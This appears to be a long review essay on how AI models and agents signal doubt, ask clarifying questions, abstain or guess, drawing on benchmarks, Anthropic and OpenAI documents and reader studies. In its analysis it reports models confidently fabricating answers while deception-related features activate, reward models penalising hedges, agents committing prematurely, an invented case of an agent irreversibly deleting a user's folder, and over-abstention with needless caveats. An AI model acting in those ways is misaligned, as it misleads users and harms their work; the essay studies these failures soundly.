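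The researchers tested the models on mathematics and on history, science and medical questions from *AbstentionBench*. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Method | Incomplete: gap detected | Incomplete: abstained | Complete: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B | Original | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek 14B | Added instruction | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek 14B | Reinforcement learning without the block | 64.7 | 52.7 | 90.3 |
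| DeepSeek 14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | Original | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | Added instruction | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Reinforcement learning without the block | 69.4 | 63.6 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated cases where a model detected that information was missing but answered anyway, partly because its format leaves the model no room to keep reasoning after an "unanswerable" verdict. However, Qwen3 detected missing information no more often with Judge-Then-Solve than with a simple instruction, and it missed over a quarter of cases.

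The training also made the models less likely to answer complete questions. The DeepSeek model went from answering all of them to declining 7.6%. Its responses to these questions became half as long, which saves computation, but its accuracy on them fell by five percentage points. Qwen3 answered only 76.8% of complete questions after the first stage of training, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. The researchers found no harm to performance on olympiad mathematics from training on incomplete problems, but they ran that test on models trained without the block.

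Judge-Then-Solve is the closest any trained method has come to a distinct form of reasoning that can admit ignorance. It also weakens the claim that such reasoning needs a new architecture, because it consists entirely of ordinary text from an ordinary model.

### Gaps that appear during the work

A model can decide whether to ask for more information before it starts on a pizza problem, because all the relevant facts fit in a few sentences. In longer work, missing information may become apparent only after the model has started.

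The reward in Judge-Then-Solve discourages a model from correcting an early mistake about whether a question is answerable. Suppose the model calls an incomplete question answerable, then notices the gap while solving it. If it invents an answer, it earns about two points, one for the format and one for matching its verdict. If it abstains, it earns only one, because the reply contradicts the verdict. GRIL lets a model ask on a later turn, but in training that turn comes after the program has rejected an answer, a warning that real users often can't give.

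The problem is more serious for agents, which are language models that take actions such as running code or sending messages. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information. In one task, the agent must find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told how short a quick one is. The agent can question a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about the planned gaps.

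On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Judging what was missing only at the start would therefore have missed most of the gaps the agent was able to find. This is the best evidence here for stopping midway, although contradictions were easier to spot from the description than missing or ambiguous details.

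### How often agents ask

Even with full access, agents in *HiL-Bench* usually asked too little. When Claude Opus 4.6 had all the information, it solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for some of the information, it solved 39.3%. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. On the software tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask.

These drops make the agents' judgement look somewhat worse than it is, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If it had an independent 80% chance of finding each gap, it would find all four in a task only 41% of the time. But the agents found far fewer than 80% of the gaps. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of them in the database tasks, and only a little over half of its questions were relevant. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for relevant questions.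 The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database tasks.

Other benchmarks measure asking in different ways. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained to ask did so on 85.6% of vague instructions, and correctly judged whether an instruction needed a question 83.95% of the time. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts only explicit requests to the user as clarifications, not doubt in the agent's private reasoning. But it counts a request even if the agent keeps working without waiting for a reply, so a high rate of asking doesn't necessarily mean that the agent pauses.

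Evidence from real use is more favourable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. A blog post by the software company Cosmic gives the rates on these tasks as 16.4% of turns for clarification and 7.1% for interruptions.

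Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and get approval for an action (11%). Only some of these stops resemble the request for a dog's weight. In the others, the agent may have enough information to continue but leaves a decision to the user.

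Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude's sense of its own uncertainty is somewhat calibrated, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data on interruptions partly support this caution. In 32% of interruptions, people provided missing technical context or corrections, some of which Claude might have obtained by asking earlier. The evidence is also limited because Claude classified the sessions and Anthropic was reporting on its own product.

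According to *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic trains Claude by putting it in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause instead of making an assumption.

### When a question comes too late

An unstated assumption can do more damage in an agent's work than in a chat, because later actions build on it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each user message to Claude Code led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The user may not see the result until all of them are done.

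The risk varies by task. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found premature commitments in 60 of 540 agent runs (11.1%) on the benchmark tau2-bench, with rates of 19.3% on airline tasks and 0.8% on retail tasks. Automated checks of the result may miss premature commitments. GPT-4.1-class models acting as judges passed between 9 and 11 of the 11 cases that people had confirmed as premature commitments.

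*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures how much delay in getting missing information matters. Its example is an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. In the experiments, the researchers removed information from tasks and had a simulated user supply it at a set point in the work, whether or not the agent had noticed the gap. The table gives the percentage of tool-use tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts. "Goal" means what to produce, and "input" means which data to use.

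| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80 | 57 |
| 10% of the way through | 78 | 46 |
| 30% | 50 | 36 |
| 50% | 44 | 36 |
| 70% | 39 | 32 |
| 90% | 39 | 25 |
| Never | 40 | 33 |

Agents that learned the goal after 10% of the work did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway, though on these tasks the advantage by then was only three percentage points. Agents that received input information at 90% did worse than those that never received it. The groups were small, and the pattern differed for missing rules in software tasks, where supplying the rules at 90% still raised success from 56% to 68%.

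When the agents could ask questions themselves, they didn't ask early enough. In 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average first asking halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

These findings are in tension with those of *HiL-Bench*, in which many gaps became apparent only during exploration. An agent can account for both by asking about the goal before it starts and about details when it reaches them. This requires at least two opportunities to stop, and Judge-Then-Solve provides only the one before the agent starts.

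A monitor that detects when an agent has settled too early might help the agent time its questions. Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for a signal of this in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required document searches, and compared the model's hidden states across runs at the fourth step. When the states were more similar, the runs varied less in length, with a correlation of −0.35. Much of this correlation came from runs that had retrieved the same documents.

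The signal doesn't distinguish a well-founded conclusion from a mistaken one. Average similarity was 0.90 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 on questions it usually got wrong with a consistent answer. When Mehta and Datta told the agent partway through to commit to a strategy, its runs varied less than when they added neutral text of the same length, but its accuracy did not improve (90.8%, compared with 92.3% for the ordinary agent). They recommend using the signal to choose which cases need more evidence or human review, and only alongside a separate check of the answer.

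### The cost of asking

Every question takes up the user's time, and if the user is away, the work stops. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, finds that extra questions can waste effort without improving the result, because the replies also bring irrelevant or unusable information into the agent's context. Requests for approval provide no protection if the user approves everything without reading it, and Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests.

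Claude Code's Plan Mode reduces interruptions by showing the user the whole plan, which the user can edit and approve before the agent acts. This fits the finding that information about the goal is most valuable at the start. The plan can't cover gaps that neither the user nor the agent has discovered, so the agent still has to be able to stop later.

An agent should ask a question when the chance that its assumption is wrong, multiplied by the harm the mistake would do, exceeds the harm of interrupting the user. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a wrong assumption would waste 30 minutes and a question takes the user one minute. If the assumption has a 20% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 6 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 36 seconds, so the agent should go ahead without asking and state its assumption.

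An agent has good reason to ask before taking an action that nobody can undo, such as emailing a customer, even when it is fairly sure. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface are irreversible, so agents could ask before every one without interrupting people often. For reversible work, whether to ask also depends on what the question is about. Claude Code's users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, which suggests they would rather answer a question about fiscal quarters than one about which file to edit.

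## The case for expressing doubt as people do

A model that goes ahead without asking should state what it assumed and how sure it is, and the user then has to interpret the wording. Ulmer and colleagues argue that users will understand and trust a model's doubt only if the model follows some of the conventions people use with each other. They call this anthropomimetic, or human-imitating, uncertainty.

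The case for expressing doubt as people do is the most direct challenge to giving models their own way of admitting ignorance. Everyone has had practice with "I think" and "probably", but a special symbol or an unexplained halt would be new to every user. Ulmer and colleagues expect users to treat any conversational system somewhat like a person, and they want its expressions of doubt to mean what users will take them to mean. They don't want models to seem more human than they already do.

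### How people hedge

Someone who says "It's possible that Mo will pass the exam" commits to less than someone who says "Mo will pass the exam." Linguists call words such as "possible", "might" and "certainly" epistemic markers. A marker that weakens a claim is a hedge, and one that reinforces it is a strengthener. Listeners decide how far to trust a claim partly from these markers, and partly from what they know about the speaker and how plausible the claim sounds.

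Words for doubt are imprecise, however. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%. A doctor who calls a side effect possible might mean that it affects one patient in five, while the listener imagines four in five.

Some of this variation is systematic. People take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event. They also assign a higher probability to "possible" when a doctor uses it about deafness than about insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. Speakers often hedge to soften bad news, and listeners seem to correct for that.

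Hedging serves other social purposes. People hedge more with a boss or a teacher than with an equal, and they hedge to limit the blame if they turn out to be wrong. This can work, because confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose more credibility than people who hedged once listeners discover a mistake.

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, found more agreement than the range for "possible" might suggest. They showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thought rain was, on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. Each of 14 phrases received 188 ratings. People's ratings varied, but the most common rating for each phrase rose steadily from the least confident phrases to the most confident.

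The sentences were about strangers and neutral matters, such as whether someone's boss has two pets, so there was little bad news to correct for. Even so, the result suggests that words convey the order of probabilities better than their size. A reader who sees "likely" beside one claim and "possible" beside another will probably know which to check first, but not how much to trust either.

### Why a percentage can mislead

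A percentage is less vague than "possible" but can suggest more precision than the speaker has. People often say 50 when they mean 47, and listeners treat round numbers, including most multiples of 5, as approximate. They take a figure such as 52 to mean that the speaker has a reason to prefer it to 50. A language model that reports 52% confidence usually has no such reason, and readers who are uncomfortable with numbers may misunderstand the figure anyway.

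Grammar also affects how people respond to expressed doubt. In one experiment that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people found statements like "It is 60% certain" more trustworthy, but found "I am 60% certain" more agreeable and engaging. A developer could therefore raise users' trust by changing the wording, without making the model more accurate.

People tend to prefer expressing uncertainty in words but hearing it in numbers. Ulmer and colleagues add that speakers favour numbers in fields where misunderstandings have serious consequences, such as medicine and intelligence analysis. But judging by its title, one of the studies they cite for medicine found that most family doctors describe the risks of drug reactions in words.

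A model can round its percentages as people do, so the danger of false precision isn't a decisive reason to avoid them. Even a rough "60%" lets a reader or a program apply a confidence threshold, which "probably" does not. Ulmer and colleagues leave the choice between words and numbers partly open, but lean towards words where absolute precision isn't essential.

### How models express doubt

Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on verbalised uncertainty published since 2022 and found that 61% of the methods used numbers, usually on a scale such as 0 to 1 or 1 to 100. Only 19% considered fluent expressions, in which the doubt forms part of the answer's own sentences. To get models to express doubt, 78% of the methods used prompting and 14% used supervised fine-tuning. Numbers are popular partly because they are easy to score. A program can compare "70%" with the model's accuracy, but before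 it can score "probably", someone has to decide what probability the word stands for.

Expressing doubt in ordinary sentences helps a model pause mid-answer, because it can state the doubt where it arises. If a model tells a dog owner to give 50 mg of a drug and adds "Confidence: 60%", the owner can't tell whether the doubt is about the dose per kilogram, the dog's weight or the arithmetic. "At 5 mg per kilogram, that would be 50 mg if she weighs about 10 kg" shows that the weight is an assumption. The model needs no new architecture to write that sentence, but it does need to recognise that it has assumed the weight.

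Ulmer and colleagues also tested how consistently models express doubt. They put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, while varying the role the model had to play. The roles included an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation and a citizen at an audience with a monarch. The instructions told the model to choose whether to express its confidence as a percentage, in words or not at all.

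With no special role, most models gave no indication of confidence or used only one form. With the monarch, they almost always expressed confidence, and often combined words with a percentage despite the instruction. Calibration varied drastically between roles on identical questions, with errors of up to 44%. An error that large would arise if, for example, a model attached 90% confidence to every answer and was right 46% of the time.

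For words, the researchers used a measure called Yule's Y. Let a be the number of right answers with a strengthener, b wrong answers with a strengthener, c right answers with a hedge and d wrong answers with a hedge. Then

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc))

The score is 1 if a model uses strengtheners only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones, and −1 if it does the reverse. The models' scores ranged from 1 to below zero, where a model hedges more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

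These tests probably exaggerate how erratic the models would be in ordinary use, because prompts about impressing a boss or avoiding suspicion encourage the model to play a role. The scores for words also depend on which words count as hedges. The researchers count "will", "should" and "I believe" as strengtheners, but many people would call "I believe" a hedge.

### Which human habits to copy

An audience with a monarch illustrates a problem with having models express doubt as people do. People hedge more with their superiors, so a model that imitates them well will do the same. But hedging out of deference doesn't help the monarch tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that learned every human convention would express doubt that depended on rank and politeness as well as on evidence.

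Ulmer and colleagues avoid this problem by asking models to imitate people only in part. They want models to copy the consistency of individual speakers. Different people mean different things by "probably", but each person tends to use such words consistently, so a colleague can learn what that person means. They would also have models adapt to the user's knowledge and tolerance for risk, and explain why they are uncertain.

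Consistent wording conflicts with some of their own evidence about listeners. If a model said "possible" whenever it assigned a probability of 40%, its wording would be consistent, but people would still take the word to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia. To be understood equally well in both cases, the model would have to vary its wording with the severity of the illness.

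One solution is to judge the wording by what it leads a listener to do. Ulmer and colleagues describe LACIE, a method that trains a model as speaker by pairing it with a second model as listener. LACIE chooses which replies to reinforce based on how uncertain the speaker is, whether the listener accepts the answer and whether the answer is right. The idea seems sound, but the quality of the simulated listener limits how well the training can work.

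Belem and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about that. Seven of the ten language models they tested translated phrases of doubt into numbers much as people do. But the models' readings shifted with whether the statement was true, and by much more than people's did. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are the main cause of climate change, but mentioned only a "possible link" between early vaccination and a higher chance of autism. ChatGPT's judgement of the science was reasonable, but the user had asked for a description of the text. If the listener in training already knows the answers, it may accept a true claim however heavily the speaker hedges, and the speaker would learn little about how its words affect someone who doesn't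 know.

People's usual defences against falsehoods also work less well with language models. A person who confidently states falsehoods may have a motive that a wary listener can look for, but a model can do the same without any intent to deceive. Users see only the model's response, not the process that produced it. They often ask about subjects they don't know, so they can't easily judge whether the response is plausible. Ulmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that users know models can hallucinate but check responses only when the stakes are high.

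Models also tend to agree with their users, and a user's uncertainty can influence how much uncertainty a model expresses. If a nervous user gets a hesitant answer and a confident user gets a firm one, the model's doubt mostly reflects the user's confidence. An agreeable tone can also make users less critical. These points support the case for making doubt sound less human, at least where a familiar manner would win more trust than the model's accuracy justifies.

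### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers have had to choose a style before researchers settled the matter. OpenAI sets out its choice in the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec's rules describe the behaviour OpenAI is aiming for, not what its models reliably do.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) largely followed human convention, telling models to express doubt in conversational language and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. A model with no leading guess might say "I don't know" or "I'm not sure", and one with a decent guess might say "I think", "I believe" or "It might be". If the source of the doubt could matter, it might say "If my calculations are correct". OpenAI therefore treats "I believe" as an expression of doubt, while the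 list that Ulmer and colleagues used treats it as an expression of confidence, which illustrates how hard it is to fix the meaning of such phrases.

As a rule of thumb, a model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does. It should be more explicit when its uncertainty is greater and when an error could do more harm. OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst:

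1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

OpenAI's ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine when a model should hedge or abstain, because that also depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose, with invented values, that a confident answer is worth 1 if right and −1 if wrong, a hedged answer is worth 0.8 if right and −0.5 if wrong, and abstaining is worth 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, a hedged answer is worth 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining when p is above about 38%. A confident answer is worth p − (1 − p), which is better than hedging when p is above about 71%. The model should then abstain below 38%, hedge between 38% and 71%, and answer plainly above that. But if a hedged answer is worth 0.5 if right and −0.6 if wrong, which also fits the ranking,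 hedging is never the best choice, and the model should switch directly from abstaining to a confident answer at 50%.

The examples in the document are more specific about when to ask and when to guess.

| Request | Reply that OpenAI accepts | Reply that it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | List those in Rochester, New York, and invite a correction if the user meant another Rochester | Ask which Rochester |
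| The roster of "the giants", with no clue to the sport | Ask which team | List the San Francisco Giants |
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about tone and shared memories | Write a generic card |
| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medication | Guess that it looks like ibuprofen, or say only "I can't answer that" |

The pill bottle example is the closest match to the one about the dog's dose. "It looks like ibuprofen" is hedged, but OpenAI still counts it as a violation, presumably because someone might act on the guess. The bare refusal is also a violation, since it doesn't tell the user that a readable name would help.

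Outside such cases, models should typically attempt the task and mention what information would improve the result. Where possible, they should ask for that information and start work at the same time. This is close to the opposite of a mandatory pause. The document also allows stopping partway. In an example about a hard mathematics problem, the model reports the answer it reached, names an assumption it isn't sure of and offers to keep working. OpenAI labels this reply "minor issues", which is better than a violation but worse than a correct solution.

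These rules are guidelines, the lowest of the framework's five levels of authority, so developer and user instructions take precedence over them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further revision in August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Users don't always welcome doubt. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats and dead ends, and attributed the change to user feedback. The update also reduced overly declarative phrasing, so OpenAI wasn't simply making the model sound more certain. But a caveat that interrupts one user's conversation may prevent another user's mistake, and the user who was interrupted is more likely to notice the caveat.

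### What readers do with doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how people act on a model's expressions of confidence. Participants played a trivia game with a fictional AI agent called Marvin. The questions asked for obscure capital cities, so that players would judge by Marvin's wording, not their own knowledge. They could accept Marvin's answer or choose to look it up later.

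In the first version, 25 participants each saw 106 questions with only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's…". They accepted nearly 90% of replies that began with an expression of certainty, and nearly 90% of plain statements such as "The answer is…". After a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Readers evidently treat the absence of doubt as a sign of confidence. So if a model hedges only occasionally, all its unhedged answers seem reliable, whether or not it has checked them.

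This also affects designs that stop partway through an answer. HALT can leave doubtful facts out of a biography without marking the omission, and people who treat unhedged text as confident may not suspect that anything is missing.

In the other versions, participants saw full answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. Accepting a right answer earned a point, accepting a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer earned nothing. Each version had 25 new participants. In the first of these versions, Marvin's wording always matched its accuracy. In the second, it worded five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds, and in the third it hedged on five right ones. The table gives the percentage of good decisions.

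| Marvin's wording | Rounds with misleading wording | Accurate rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always accurate | None | 97 |
| Overconfident early on | 76 | 86 |
| Underconfident early on | 66 | 98 |

With accurate wording, players did well almost immediately. They accepted 94% of strengthened answers and 7% of hedged ones in the early rounds, and about 99% and 1% later. They recovered fully from Marvin's early underconfidence but not from early overconfidence, even though Marvin's wording was accurate for the last 30 rounds. This fits the finding that human speakers lose credibility when they are confidently wrong.

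Zhou and colleagues conclude that people relied too heavily on the overconfident Marvin, because they accepted 81% of its strengthened answers in the first 20 rounds when only 66% of those were right. But under the game's rules, accepting an answer gains points on average whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. At 66%, accepting every strengthened answer would have gained about a third of a point each time, while looking them up gained nothing. The players' reliance was therefore reasonable in the game, though it would be dangerous with medical doses. Overconfidence also did lasting damage, which is more convincing evidence against it. After the wording became accurate, players could have made perfect decisions by accepting every strengthened answer and no hedged ones, but many had apparently lost confidence in that rule.

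The scores may also be too high. To exclude people who weren't taking part seriously, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants, which would also have removed anyone who tried but misread the hedges. All participants were in the United States and played for points in a game, with no real consequences. But Marvin's answers were scripted, so later progress in AI doesn't make the findings about readers obsolete.

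Belem and colleagues cite the Marvin study, along with other experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Steyvers and colleagues, as showing that people change their view of whether a model is right when its answer expresses uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues also credit Steyvers and colleagues with showing that people struggle to identify a model's wrong answers. Readers therefore depend on the model to express doubt where its answers may be wrong.

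### Why models learned not to hedge

The models available in 2023 rarely indicated how confident they were unless prompted to. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice questions in 49 different ways. Only 5% of replies to the basic prompt expressed any confidence or doubt, compared with 65% when the prompt asked for it. Across all the prompts that asked for reasoning or confidence, models used expressions of certainty more often than hedges (20% of replies compared with 14%). Answers expressed with certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%, while random guessing would score 25%. The wording therefore carried some information, but expressions of certainty were a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

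Base models, which had only been pretrained, hedged more often than they used strengtheners. After preference training, the pattern reversed. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project 183 questions with replies in 30 wordings. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for hedges. A language model trained to maximise such scores would learn to avoid hedging.

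The underlying preference data show a weaker effect. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%), so raters weren't rewarding bold language. They may have disliked hedging itself, or the hedged replies may have been worse in other ways, since the comparison doesn't control for answer quality. The effect in the reward model is clearer because that test varied only the wording, but it covered only one model.

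Developers could correct this bias and still have models express doubt as people do. Zhou and colleagues suggest training raters to notice their bias against hedges and adding better examples of doubt to the preference data. They also recommend that models hedge without being asked and save plain statements for answers they are confident in. Readers who take a plain statement as a sign of confidence would then be right.

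### A human hedge or a machine signal

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless question whether models should imitate human language. They suggest that models could express doubt in ways meant to make people think harder and rely on AI less, even if no person would talk that way. For example, a model might stop before a doubtful claim and prompt the reader to supply or check the missing fact. This supports a distinct style of output, which an ordinary model could be trained to produce.

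The Marvin experiments offer some support to both sides. Participants knew how to respond to hedges without practice, an advantage that an unfamiliar symbol would lack. But they also became more accurate as they learned how Marvin used its words, and that learning depended on the wording being reliable. People might learn to read a grey bar or a warning tone just as well if it always accompanied the doubtful answers. Readers would not have to allow for politeness or deference in a signal that no person uses, and developers could give it one fixed meaning.

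Because the game compared only different wordings, it can't show whether people read words or visual markers more accurately. A direct test could use the same game, showing one group "I'm not sure, but maybe it's…" and another an equally reliable visual marker. The first few rounds would show how well newcomers understand each signal. Later rounds, after some deliberate errors, would show which signal people still trust when they should. A third group could see the answer stop, since a missing answer is harder to overlook than a "maybe". The questions would need to include both mild and serious consequences, because severity changes how people read human hedges and might not change how they read a marker in the same way.

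Some existing designs already combine human conventions with features specific to models. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking can show a plan of its work at the start and let the user change its course mid-response. The user can then correct a wrong assumption even if the model has expressed no doubt about it. HALT's "Unsure from here" is in ordinary English, so a newcomer can understand it, but a model can reserve the phrase for one purpose, which people don't do with words like "possible".

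## The case for answering anyway

A hedge or a warning symbol still leaves the reader with an answer. People who want models to keep answering think this is usually better than stopping mid-answer, because a reader can test or correct a doubtful answer but can do little with "I don't know".

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares models that guess to pupils taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A pupil who doesn't know who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona from Mexico could write "John Smith". Alexander puts the chance of being right at 0.01%, which is still better than leaving a blank. Most pupils would be too embarrassed to try this, but a model wouldn't be, and over a long enough training run even wild guesses are sometimes rewarded. Alexander also says that features associated with deception activate in a model while it makes something up, and concludes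 that the model knows its guess is probably wrong.

This explains why models guess but doesn't justify it. Alexander treats guessing as an alignment problem, in which training rewards a high score while users want useful advice. A defence of guessing has to show that the guesses help users.

### When checking is cheap

Guesses help most when a reliable test can show which ones to keep. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. The better programs become the starting point for the next round. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) used a simpler version, with one model call per round and an independent verifier. For $28, it broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings. A model that withheld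 every proposal it doubted would be less useful for this work, since a bad proposal wastes only the time needed to test it.

Proof checkers such as Lean and Coq do the same for mathematics by accepting a proof only if every step follows. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains a Lean proof that an AI system found autonomously for a problem with no known earlier solution. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a team of AI agents that proved 4,257 lemmas in Coq in about 380 hours. When the checker rejected a proof, an agent received the error message and tried again, up to a fixed limit.

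Checking each lemma also stops errors from compounding. If each unchecked proof had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 4,257 were right would be about 1.4%. An agent that makes thousands of unchecked decisions in a long task has the same problem.

Many kinds of work have no such checker. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) used a system like AlphaEvolve to look for bijections, which are rules that pair off the members of two sets. A program could verify the counts, but not whether the proposed objects made sense. Some had long, promising definitions that turned out to be nonsense when the researchers tried to construct an example.

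Human checking can take far more effort than producing the guess. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted all ten for $117. Grading the 39 solutions from the four systems took 30 expert mathematicians, with at least two for each solution. Seven problems received at least one passing solution, but the referees often found proofs that covered routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. A reader who checked only the easier steps could place too much confidence in such a proof.

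Google DeepMind designed its mathematics agent, Aletheia, to give up when it can't find a convincing proof. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions on an earlier set of ten problems. Both versions offered solutions to the same six, and for each of the six, most experts judged at least one solution correct. On the other four, the versions reported "No solution found" or did not answer in time. In one case, another model had rejected a finished solution in a final check. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would trade some problem-solving ability for accuracy, because experts have limited time to check proofs. In *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, Luong and Mirrokni (2026) say that Aletheia's ability to admit failure made researchers more efficient, though they give no figure.

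Factual writing can also be much cheaper to produce than to check. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of AI-generated misinformation, the cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, while fact-checking it with an AI agent cost over 20 cents.

### The same answer in two settings

Suppose an agent is 60% confident that a folder on a user's computer is an unused copy. Deleting the folder would save the user ten minutes of sorting if the agent is right, but destroy 40 hours of work if it is wrong. The user can check with a one-minute comparison. The numbers are invented.

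| What the agent does | Expected gain, in minutes | Confidence needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user, who checks before deleting | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 | 10% |
| Deletes the folder permanently | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2,400 = −954 | 99.6% |

Withholding the guess would gain nothing, so the agent should share it and pause before acting. But the expected gain disappears if, in more than about one case in 190, the user approves the deletion without checking.

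People may check less as work gets longer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical analysis, suggests that chatbots and image generators caught on early because people can easily judge their output. It predicts that as automation gets cheaper and checking does not, companies will increasingly deploy work that nobody has verified.

### What abstention costs

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a model that has well-calibrated confidence and gets 25% of factual questions wrong. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. If both error rates are shares of all questions asked, then out of 1,000 questions it gives up 390 of its 750 right answers to avoid 200 of its 250 errors. This is worthwhile only if an error does at least about twice as much harm as a right answer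 does good, which is probably the case for questions about drug doses but not for pub quiz questions.

The loss depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The simulated model scored 0.71. Yona and colleagues found scores of up to 0.85 in published tests on realistic factual questions. At that score, the simulated model would still withhold about 28% of its right answers.

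A model may also abstain for reasons unrelated to doubt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an "Unknown" option to questions that models had already answered without one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had answered 78.4% of one set of logic problems correctly, but it chose "Unknown" on 42.4% of them when that option was available. Even if it abstained on every problem it had got wrong, about 49% of its abstentions were on problems it had solved before. The extra option caused this effect whatever it was called.

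Wei Xing, replying to Kalai and colleagues in 2025, argued that frequent abstention would drive users away and that estimating uncertainty takes too much computation. The first claim is plausible, given that OpenAI cut back on caveats after user feedback. But users who would leave a model that often declines to answer might stay with one that asks a short question or offers a guess labeled as uncertain. Losing users also hurts the company whether or not the guesses helped those users.

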